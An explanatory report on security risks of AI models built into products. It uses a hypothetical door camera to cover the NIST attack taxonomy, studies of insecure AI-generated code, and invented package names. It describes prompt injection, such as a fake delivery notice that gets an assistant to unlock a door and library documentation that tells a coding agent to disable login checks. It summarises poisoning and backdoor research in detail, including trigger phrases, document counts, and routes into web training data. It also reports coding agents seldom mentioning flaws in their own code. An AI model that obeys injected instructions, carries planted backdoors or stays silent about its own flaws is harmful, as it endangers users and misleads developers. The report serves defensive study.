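# Security risks of AI models built into products: tampered models, poisoned data and untrusted inputs

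## What an AI model adds to a product and where it can be attacked

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Manufacturers build these models into cameras, cars, medical scanners and office software, where they pick out pedestrians, mark suspicious tissue or answer letters. A model that works as part of a product is an embedded model, whether it runs on the device or on a remote server. An embedded model adds new ways to attack the product. An outsider can tamper with its training data, the file that stores it, or the material it processes in daily use, even if the product's code has no mistakes.

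The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides a common vocabulary for it. NIST's report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature" of learning systems. Most of what is peculiar about a model's security follows from how the model is made.

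### From pictures to a working model

A model that estimates whether a picture shows a person is mathematically a function f(x, w), where x is the picture as a long list of pixel values and w is the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. The output is a number between 0 and 1, which the product treats as the probability that the picture shows a person. Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless.

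Developers gather pictures and attach a label to each one, 1 for "person" and 0 for "no person". They also choose a loss, a formula whose value L grows as the output moves away from the label. A training program then works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss, and makes that change:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The gradient, ∇L(w), contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size. After many thousands of steps, the outputs match most of the labels. Nobody writes down what a person looks like. Any pattern in the pictures that lowers the loss can end up in the weights, including one that somebody planted in the pictures.

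When training ends, the developers save the weights to a file. A runtime, which is ordinary software, loads the file and does the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. This is called inference, and it normally doesn't change the weights. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the runtime picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any accompanying documents as one sequence of text.

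Few organisations can develop their own AI models, and many projects start by downloading an open one (Vassilev, 2025, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*). The organisation then trains that model further on a smaller set of its own data, a step called fine-tuning.

Where the weights are stored affects what the maker can check and what an attacker can copy. If the model runs on the device, the product works without a network and the maker can check the model file it ships, but anyone who buys the device and copies its storage may get the file too. If a provider hosts the model, the product sends each input over the network and receives an answer. The maker never holds the weights, so it can't check them and depends on the provider to announce changes.

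### A door camera, from data collection to daily use

A hypothetical internet-connected door camera can illustrate the points of attack. It uses two models. One is a person detector that runs on the camera and sends an alert when somebody approaches. The company that sells the camera made this detector by fine-tuning weights that a university group had put online. The other model is a language assistant that runs on an outside provider's servers. It reads the messages that couriers and guests send to the household, compares them with the alerts and the residents' wishes, and can unlock the door.

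Outsiders influence the detector through its training data long before it is installed. The university group collected its pictures from the open web, where anyone can publish. The company added clips that customers had agreed to share, and paid a contractor to label them. A stranger who posts altered pictures, a customer who stages scenes in front of the camera, or a labeller who marks certain visitors as "no person" can change what the detector learns. Planting or altering training data to make the trained model behave as an attacker wants is called data poisoning.

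The downloaded weights could also contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input, such as a particular sticker on a jacket. The publisher could have built it in, or someone who broke into the publisher's account. Altering a pre-trained model that others then build on is called model poisoning. The company's fine-tuning starts from the altered weights, and nothing in the update rule checks where they came from. Poisoned data can also plant a backdoor, and a small amount may be enough. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a joint study in which 250 tampered documents planted one in a language model. Vassilev and colleagues mention parts of the training software, such as the random number generator and third-party libraries, as other possible targets.

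The finished model file travels from the company's build server through an update to the camera's memory. An intruder anywhere along that path, or a burglar with physical access to the camera, could replace the file with another. Model integrity means that the model in use is the one its maker intended. The camera would lose this property even though the rest of its software was unchanged.

Once the product is in use, an attacker can target the model through its inputs without altering the model itself. The detector processes whatever is in front of the camera, so a visitor can wear or carry a pattern designed to make it miss people. An input altered to make a model err is called an adversarial example. The assistant processes whatever text it receives, and a message that looks like a delivery notice may contain a sentence worded as an order to open the door. This attack, called prompt injection,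 succeeds if the model treats the untrusted sentence as an instruction.

| Point of attack | Access the attacker needs | Possible effect at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and labels | A way to publish, contribute or label pictures that the developers use | The detector overlooks certain people, or works worse for everyone |
| Downloaded pre-trained weights | Control of the publisher's files or account | The company ships a backdoor without knowing it |
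| Training code and libraries | A way to change software used in training | Hidden behaviour, with clean data |
| Model file in an update or on the camera | Access to the build or update server, or to the camera's storage | The camera runs a detector that the company never tested |
| Provider's model behind the interface | Influence on the provider's data or systems | Changed behaviour in every product that uses the model |
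| Scene in front of the lens | Presence at the door | The detector misses a person or reports one who is not there |
| Messages to the household | An address to write to | The assistant unlocks the door for a stranger |
| Inputs that demand unusual amounts of computation | A way to submit inputs | Late alerts, a drained battery, an assistant that does not respond |

Half of the rows in the table describe attacks that require no break-in. The attacker posts a picture, stands on a doorstep or sends a message, all of which the product has to allow. A door camera that accepted no images of strangers, for example, would be useless. Vassilev and colleagues write that researchers and criminals have demonstrated attacks on learning systems under real-world conditions, though some rows have much more evidence behind them than others.

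### Why ordinary security is needed and falls short

A security engineer will recognise much of the table. Signed updates, restricted servers and careful handling of third-party libraries protect a model file as they protect any other file. Vassilev separates adversarial risk, which comes from people who set out to disrupt or misuse a model, from inherent risk, which includes plain errors, implementation flaws and weaknesses in the underlying platform. Bugs in the camera's program code are inherent risks, whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code. The preliminary draft of NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) follows the outcomes of its general Cybersecurity Framework, and Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* stresses that the profile adds AI-specific priorities to that framework without replacing it.

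An AI model's behaviour is learned, which makes faults harder to trace than in conventional software. When a conventional lock opens for the wrong code, an engineer can look for the faulty line in its software, correct it and explain what went wrong. The same runtime code executes a poisoned detector and a sound one, so there is no faulty line to find and a source code review would not distinguish them.

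The engineer also cannot read the model's behaviour from its weights. One of Vassilev's slides prints five sets of six learned values, and a reader cannot tell from them what the model is for or whether somebody tampered with it. The same presentation puts Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick at 400 billion values. Vassilev calls weights "meaningless to scan", but he also advises users to scan downloaded models before use. The two statements are probably consistent, because several common file formats can run program code while the runtime loads them. A scanner can find such code, but scanning the numbers does not reveal the learned behaviour. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can confirm that the weights on the camera match those the company approved, but it will also match if the weights were already bad when the company approved them.

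That leaves developers with testing, which can't cover every input. Suppose the detector takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels per value. The number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits, so developers can test only a sample. A good result suggests that the detector will work on similar pictures. It is poor evidence of how the detector will handle a picture that an attacker found by searching for failures, or one containing a trigger that the testers never thought to include.

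In June, NIST (2026) announced a proof by Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails, the restrictions developers place on a language model's behaviour, withstands every adversarial prompt. The argument extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which showed that a finite set of axioms leaves gaps, and that adding axioms to close them leaves new ones. The proof establishes that a successful prompt exists but not how to find it, and it does not rule out defences that make the search long and expensive. It concerns prompts, so it does not directly apply to the person detector. Vassilev and colleagues also make a point that applies to both models, which is that modern cryptography often relies on algorithms with formal security proofs, while the widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can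 show that they do not.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may miss prompt injection and changes in a model's behaviour. The warning was expert opinion, not based on measurements, but the door camera example makes it plausible. After a prompt injection, the unlock command comes from the right server, with valid credentials and in the correct format, so it looks like an ordinary unlocking to a monitoring system.

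Ordinary controls can still limit what such a command achieves. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST recommends giving agents, meaning language models that act through tools, minimal access and keeping their permissions separate from their choice of actions. A conventional program could keep the door locked until a resident confirms on a phone. If the message still misled the assistant, the door would open only if the resident also believed the delivery notice and confirmed.

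### NIST's classification of attacks

Vassilev and colleagues divide systems into predictive AI, which produces a label or a number, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The person detector is predictive and the assistant is generative. Within each class, they then sort attacks by the stage of the life cycle and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

Poisoning happens during training, while an evasion attack, NIST's term for the use of adversarial examples, happens during deployment. Backdoor poisoning involves both stages, because the attacker has to place the trigger in the training data and later show it to the camera.

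An attacker may want to cause an availability breakdown, which keeps others from using the system reliably; an integrity violation, which makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants; or a privacy compromise, which leaks restricted information. For generative systems, another possible goal is misuse, which means circumventing the restrictions set by the system's owner. Most of the risks covered here are integrity violations. Attacks that extract training data or copy the model are a large field of their own and are outside the scope of this report.

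Five of the listed capabilities are kinds of access. An attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the source code of the learning algorithm, or the "testing data", which, despite its name, also includes the inputs a model receives in use. An attacker with query access can submit inputs and see the answers. The sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction that applies to poisoning attacks in which the attacker can alter pictures but not their labels.

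An attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, in a white-box attack, little or none in a black-box attack, and something in between in a gray-box attack. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and use the white-box assumption mainly to test a system against the worst case. For products, though, the white-box assumption can be close to reality. A buyer who extracts the detector's file from the camera gets its weights but not its training pictures, so the attack is gray-box, but the buyer has most of the useful knowledge. The same person can only query the assistant.

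The categories overlap. The index of attacks also has a heading for supply-chain attacks, which describes a route rather than a goal, so model poisoning appears three times in the predictive half, under availability, integrity and supply chain. Anyone who cites the index should know that NIST's web page for Vassilev and colleagues has carried notice of an error on its first page since June 2025.

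A later edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, Vassilev, Oprea and two others, 2026) is still a draft. It builds on the earlier series under a new number, SP 2400-102. NIST released it on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI", because an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use the term. The abstract is otherwise almost identical to the 2025 version, and stage, goal, capability and knowledge all remain. The substantive change is the focus, which NIST (2026) describes as attacks on agentic systems, with a separate index for them. This would concern the door camera's assistant far more than its person detector.

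## How model risks differ from flaws in AI-generated code

A coding assistant is a language model that writes program code on request. Its role in a product ends when the developers accept the code, so the customer receives ordinary software that runs just as it would if a person had written it. But an embedded model is part of what the customer receives, and it keeps making decisions from new inputs for as long as the product is in use.

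*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, counts server configurations, build pipelines and security policies as AI-generated code, along with programs. A mistake in one of these can leave permissions too broad or expose a secret, but all of them are still written rules that a person can read.

### Two flaws in the door camera

Suppose the company that makes the door camera uses a coding assistant to write the firmware, the software stored on the device. A developer asks for a function that sends recorded clips to the residents' phones. The assistant's function sends the clips but doesn't check whether a request comes from a resident, so a stranger who can reach the camera over the network can download them.

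The person detector has a different flaw. It overlooks anyone wearing a certain striped pattern. The flaw came from training, whether or not somebody planted it.

| | Missing access check | Detector that ignores a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The assistant left out a rule that the developer had not mentioned | Training produced weights that give a low output when the pattern is present |
| Location | One function in the firmware | Spread over the weights, with no single wrong value |
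| Who can see it | Anyone who reads the source code or sends a request without logging in | Anyone who happens to show the pattern to the detector |
| Code review | Finds it if the reviewer knows that the clips are private | Finds nothing, because the code that runs the detector is correct |
| Code scanner | May find it, given a rule about which functions need a login | Finds nothing |

For scanners, the difference is smaller than one might expect, because they also miss some flaws in code. A code scanner compares source code with patterns of known mistakes, such as putting a visitor's text straight into a database command. A missing check leaves no suspicious line to match, and some weaknesses depend on context that the scanner does not have. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) used GitHub's scanner CodeQL for most of their tests of an early coding assistant,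 but judged every program in their missing-authentication scenarios by hand. A reviewer who knows the rule can still point to the place in the firmware where the check belongs.

### How often AI tools write insecure code

Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot in August 2021, when it was still a technical preview. They wrote 89 incomplete programs, each designed so that a careless completion would contain a particular weakness, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. In the three missing-authentication scenarios, 16 of 55 programs lacked adequate protection, although the prompts asked for things like an administrator-only page. The researchers looked only for the weakness that each scenario targeted and did not test whether the programs worked. Because they chose situations where mistakes were likely, the 40% is not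 an estimate for code in general.

Current tools are far better at producing working programs than secure ones. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six of this year's models 450 tasks derived from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task removed the code around a vulnerability, from a single function up to a whole source tree, and the model had to rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the finished program worked and ran an attack against it. The models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but even the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both functional and secure on only 25.1%.

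The results varied widely by type of weakness. The models did best on memory safety, where the defence is usually a check next to the code in question, and 34.3% of attempts passed both sets of tests. The figure was 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for code that must withhold sensitive information. Wu and colleagues attribute the low scores to rules that the description never states, such as who may do what. The camera's missing check is this kind of mistake.

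When the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two of the other three models they retested improved by more than 15 percentage points. Even with the added sentence, most tasks failed.

These figures do not show that AI tools write worse code than people do. Every task came from software whose original developers had already made the mistake, and the selection favoured large projects and complicated repairs. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model was both tested and used to help write the tasks. It ranked in the middle, so it had no obvious advantage.

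The newest independent study, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026), tested whether insecure code already in a project affects what a coding agent adds. A coding agent is an assistant that can explore a project's files, edit them and run commands. In 96 tasks, agents wrote a new web application next to existing applications that they did not need for the job. Compared with having no existing applications, insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

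The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects, where an agent has to read the surrounding code to do its work. The researchers removed code at the site of a known memory flaw in 20 cases and prepared two versions of each project, one with similar code elsewhere made safe and one with it made unsafe. They tested each agent's code with an input known to trigger the flaw. Across five agents, the share of secure results was an average of 35.4 points lower in the unsafe version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. A general reminder about security raised these figures to 100% and 68%, which still left a gap of 32 points. The exact percentages deserve less weight than the consistent direction, because the study covered only 20 cases and counted code as working if it compiled.

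Sun and colleagues also asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Without that request, warnings were rare. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in 11.8% of its final messages about vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A separate review step looks worthwhile, even with the same model. It would still miss many of the flaws, and the study did not measure how often it raises false alarms.

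### Invented packages

Most programs rely on packages, ready-made components that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the invented names and register malicious packages under them. A developer who later follows the same recommendation installs the attacker's code. This attack, called slopsquatting, requires no access to the model's training data or weights.

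Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often this opportunity arises. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and checked whether the recommended packages existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

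Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment with the same questions and five newer models. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no longer an outlier. The commercial rate has barely changed in two years. Open models as a whole may not have caught up, though. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small. Adding retrieved reference material to the prompt reduced this to 11.5%.

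The five models Churilov tested had 104 invented package names in common, so one malicious package could reach users of several providers. Attackers do not seem to be exploiting this on a large scale. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had a registered package about six months later, and Churilov could confirm malware in one. At least 23 other names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had since removed. The study is a preprint by a single researcher, who lowered his earlier rates by about a fifth after checking names against the live registries. He tested single answers rather than agents that look packages up.

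Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an experiment in which Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing. It had 30,000 downloads in three months. Download counts can include automated copying, so they do not show how many products contained the package.

Checking that a recommended package exists works only until an attacker registers the name, after which the check passes. Developers also need to check who published the package and how old it is, as they would with a package that a colleague recommended. If a malicious package ends up in the camera's firmware, the camera has a conventional supply-chain problem, because the language model that invented the name is not in the camera.

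### Poisoned and misled coding assistants

The distinction is harder to apply when somebody attacks the coding assistant itself. Suppose an attacker poisons the assistant's training data so that the assistant leaves out access checks in camera firmware. The assistant then has a model integrity problem, while the firmware has the same flaw as before, a missing access check. A reviewer can find it in the same place, and a few lines of code will repair it.

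The company may never learn about an attack. Pearce and colleagues point out that Copilot was trained on vast amounts of unvetted public code, which certainly included exploitable bugs, so an assistant can learn to write insecure code without any attacker. Unpoisoned models often failed on access control in the tests by Wu and colleagues, so one missing check is little evidence of poisoning. If the company discovered that its assistant was poisoned, it would have to replace the tool and re-examine everything the tool had written.

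An attacker can also mislead an unmodified model through the project's files. The camera company might include an outside library whose documentation contains an instruction for AI tools to disable login checks for testing. If the coding agent follows that instruction, the attack is a successful prompt injection. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) examines this type of attack in AI coding editors. The injected text affects the agent on the developer's computer, but the customer again receives firmware without an access check, which an attacker can exploit without sending the finished camera a prompt.

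An attacker may not even need an explicit instruction. Sun and colleagues excluded deliberately planted code from their experiments, but they note that such an attack would use the mechanism they measured. Someone who gets one vulnerable function accepted into a project could affect later functions that agents model on it. The 35-point difference suggests this is a serious possibility, though an attacker would first have to get the vulnerable function past the project's reviewers.

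In these cases the model risk is in the developer's tool, while the code flaw ends up in the shipped product. The damage can spread further because coding agents can run commands. A misled agent might leak the key the company uses to sign its updates, and an attacker with that key could send the cameras a different person detector. The attack on the tool would then also have caused a model integrity problem in the product.

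### Whether the distinction is artificial

Model risks and flaws in AI-generated code can both make a product exploitable, and a resident whose home has been burgled will not care which kind let the burglar in. The two can also combine without any attack on the developer's tools. For instance, if the coding assistant writes an update function that never verifies the model file, an attacker could exploit that code to replace the detector. A manufacturer that assessed the firmware and the detector in complete isolation would overlook this route, which gives some support to the view that manufacturers need not distinguish between the two kinds of flaw.

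The manufacturer still has to repair each flaw differently. To repair the firmware, a developer adds the access check and a test that confirms the camera refuses requests without a login. The check then applies to every request that passes through the function. To repair the detector, the company might retrain it with pictures of people in stripes. A test can show that it now detects people in similar stripes, but can't rule out that it misses people in some other pattern. The retraining may also have changed how the detector behaves in scenes it used to handle correctly.

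The two flaws also call for different precautions. Security reminders, human review and a second AI review can reduce the number of flaws in the firmware. Requiring a person to approve all AI-written code would be sensible, but it would do nothing about the stripes. To address those, the company has to control its training data, test the detector against people who are trying to evade it, and limit what depends on the detector's output. It has to keep doing this for as long as it sells the camera. It could stop using the coding assistant at any time, although that would not repair the cameras it had already sold.

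A missing access check in firmware is equally exploitable and needs the same fix whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code. Knowing that a tool wrote it mainly helps reviewers decide how much review the code needs and where else to look for the same mistake.

Both kinds of risk make record-keeping harder. A bill of materials lists the components in a product, so the manufacturer can tell which products a newly discovered flaw affects. Trent (2026), in *SBOMs Under Pressure*, a post on his personal blog, argues that the usual tools handle model weights poorly and miss code that an assistant has copied or paraphrased from an existing library. The weights are at least a separate file, which the company can list with a version number and a hash. A paraphrased function has no package name or version to list, so the company may not realise that a warning about the original library applies to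 its camera.

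## Poisoned training data

A model's weights file is easy to list as a component, but the training data is much harder to account for because it may include pages and pictures from millions of strangers. Data poisoning takes advantage of this difficulty.

Let D be the developers' own examples and P the examples an attacker adds. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the loss on the combined data as a weighted average. With w for the weights, as before, it is

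L(w) = (1 − ε) L_D(w) + ε L_P(w)

Here ε is the attacker's share of the data, and L_D and L_P are the average losses on the two sets. Training looks for the weights w* that minimize L(w). The attacker chooses P so that w* also serves the attacker's own goal. With the door camera, that goal could be to raise the share of pictures with a certain sticker in which the detector reports no person. The developers do not measure this share and only see the loss fall as usual.

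To choose the best P, an attacker would have to predict the result of a training run for every candidate. In most of the experiments below, researchers simply wrote examples of the behaviour they wanted and relied on the model to learn it during training.

A small ε can be enough when the poisoned examples barely conflict with the developers' data. If the attacker labels ordinary pictures of people "no person", thousands of correct examples counteract the false labels during training. But hardly any of the developers' pictures contain the sticker, so L_D barely depends on how the detector responds to it. A few poisoned examples can therefore determine that response.

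### What the attacker may want

Some attackers want the model to work worse for everyone. They can do this by flipping labels or adding junk. Halder and colleagues trained language models on text with a controlled share of random poison and compared each one with an otherwise identical clean model. Their measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model is choosing, so higher is worse. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately followed a power law:

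Δ ≈ C εᵃ

If the loss changed smoothly with ε, the exponent a would generally be 2, and halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they drifted with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that rare but informative examples cause this in real language models. The damage depends on the attacker's share of the data, and Halder and colleagues had to use larger shares than researchers who study backdoors. General damage would probably also show up in ordinary tests.

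A targeted attack changes the model's answers on one subject and leaves its other answers unchanged. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) made language models favour one product over a competitor, or state a chosen falsehood, such as that California is larger than Texas. Unlike a backdoor attack, which changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger, these attacks needed no trigger and affected every user who asked about the subject.

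An attacker can sometimes poison training data even when every label is correct. Suppose a stranger can contribute pictures to the camera company, but a contractor labels them. The stranger takes a photograph of an empty porch and alters it slightly, so that the detector's internal numbers for it resemble those for a particular visitor. The contractor sees an empty porch and correctly labels it "no person". Training on this picture can then make the detector more likely to label the visitor "no person" too, and checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

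In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only valid lists of integers, so the 5,000 examples contained no German. A fresh copy of the same model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 number lists that the unmodified model had made for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered 72% of test questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, but answered in English if it mentioned other names.

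Clarke and colleagues use a simple regression model to explain why clean data made the backdoor stronger. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model can't learn which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the explanation for the German. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, adding 9,000 correctly labelled images raised a classifier's error rate on digits with the trigger patch from 9.8% to 60.5%. The added data has to resemble the poisoned data. Unrelated data weakened the effect, and with too few poisoned examples the backdoor failed no matter how much clean data there was.

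### Routes into the data

Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. A domain on the list may lapse after publication, and an attacker who buys it can put other pictures at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and its later users see different content. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M this way would cost about $60. That is about 40,000 of the dataset's roughly 400 million captioned pictures.

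Carlini and colleagues also described an attack that needs no lasting control of a page. The process that made Wikipedia's official snapshots visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out, to the minute, when it would reach a given article and edit the article just before. Volunteers might later undo the edit, but the snapshot would still contain it. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could modify 6.5% of the English Wikipedia in this way.

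Since then, attention has moved from Wikipedia to the rest of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, note that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a dataset for training open language models, while the web archive Common Crawl supplies 97%. They asked how often a comment posted under somebody else's article would end up in such a dataset. Of 181,857 archived pages, 3.4% had a comment section. Software that extracts the main text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives the chance for a page picked at random:

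0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At this rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Logins and moderators would raise that figure. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments on stored copies of pages and did not test whether real sites would have deleted them. They also examined advertisements and found that these would not work, because crawlers leave them out of the text they extract.

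Attackers can also poison a product maker's own data. If developers train an assistant on users' ratings, an attacker can rate bad answers highly. Souly, Rando and colleagues mention earlier work that planted backdoors through such preference data (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They also note that fine-tuning examples often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although researchers have studied the feasibility of this less closely.

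### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published the joint study mentioned earlier. It found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of very different sizes. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data.

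The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

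A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

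The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. Anthropic's own account of the study shows the smallest model ending at about 240 and the two largest between 400 and 500, so the larger models were no better protected. With 500 documents, the curves for the four sizes mostly overlapped.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For a model with N weights, the attacker's share of the training text is

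ε = 420,000 / (20 N)

The numerator stays the same while the denominator grows with the model. Doubling the model therefore halves the share.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share of 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

A fixed share of 0.1%, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, would be about 155,000 documents of this length for the largest model. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because there are more places to plant text and the attacker doesn't need to plant more of it. Anthropic is less alarmed, arguing that attackers were limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their pages into the training data, and that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page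 longer.

It is less clear why the number of poisoned examples needed should stay constant. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the additional clean text. The clean text also rarely contains the trigger, so it does little to weaken what the model learns about it. In follow-up tests on an existing model with 6.9 billion weights, the researchers planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many into the same training step made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of successive updates.

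The pattern held in fine-tuning too. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They repeated the test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public fine-tuning service. In a version with the German backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced an attack success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, changing the step size raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

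Producing gibberish after an odd phrase is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They did not test models with more than 13 billion weights, and commercial models can be far larger. The main experiment also did not include the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Fine-tuning a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 or more German questions with English answers reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, and the same kind of training brought it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-weight model. However, those examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted could not choose them so well.

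### Harder behaviours and later training

Zhang and colleagues had already tested whether the effects of poisoning survive later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the data for models of up to 7 billion weights, then trained the models on example answers and on human preferences between answers, as developers do to make a chatbot. Poisoning that made the models produce gibberish, leak the user's prompt or express false beliefs persisted to a measurable degree, and the gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. A backdoor meant to make the models answer harmful requests did not persist.

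Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch and turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. They poisoned only the pretraining data. The later stages used clean example answers, clean preferences and rewards for completed tasks. The poisoned data trained the models to run a command that fetches and executes an attacker's program when a folder path contained a certain company's name. A user at that company could trigger this with an ordinary request.

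When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the finished 4-billion-weight agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, and in 50.9% of single attempts. Its scores on normal tasks matched those of a clean model. The success rate depended heavily on how the poison was written. Documents stating in ordinary prose that such a path calls for the command produced the 92.7% figure, while sample conversations demonstrating the behaviour reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose taught the model a supposed fact, which nothing in later training contradicted.

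Results in the same paper suggest that 250 documents are not enough for every attack. In all five runs with 250 documents, the attack success rate was 0%. With 2,500 documents, it was at most 1.4% after the full training. These were single, noisy runs. The documents were also much shorter than those in the gibberish experiment, at roughly 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens. The 2,500-document runs, with about 500,000 tokens, are the fairer comparison, and they still mostly failed. The command backdoor did work at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents.

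This also makes the estimate for web comments less certain. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain far less text than the 250 documents in the gibberish study.

It is unclear whether larger models are more at risk. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they planted preferences for one company over another. After instruction training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The results may differ because Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor. Ordinary training examples can overwrite a general preference, but they are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger and so unlikely to correct it. Neither team tested a model close to the size of the leading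 commercial ones.

### False statements in medical models

Alber and colleagues, cited in the review *Generative AI and health misinformation*, demonstrated that medical language models are vulnerable to poisoning of their training data. The attacker's documents only have to repeat something false about a drug or a vaccine, and need no trigger or strange text. The resulting errors are harder to notice than gibberish, so a medical assistant that confidently recommends the wrong treatment could stay in use for months.

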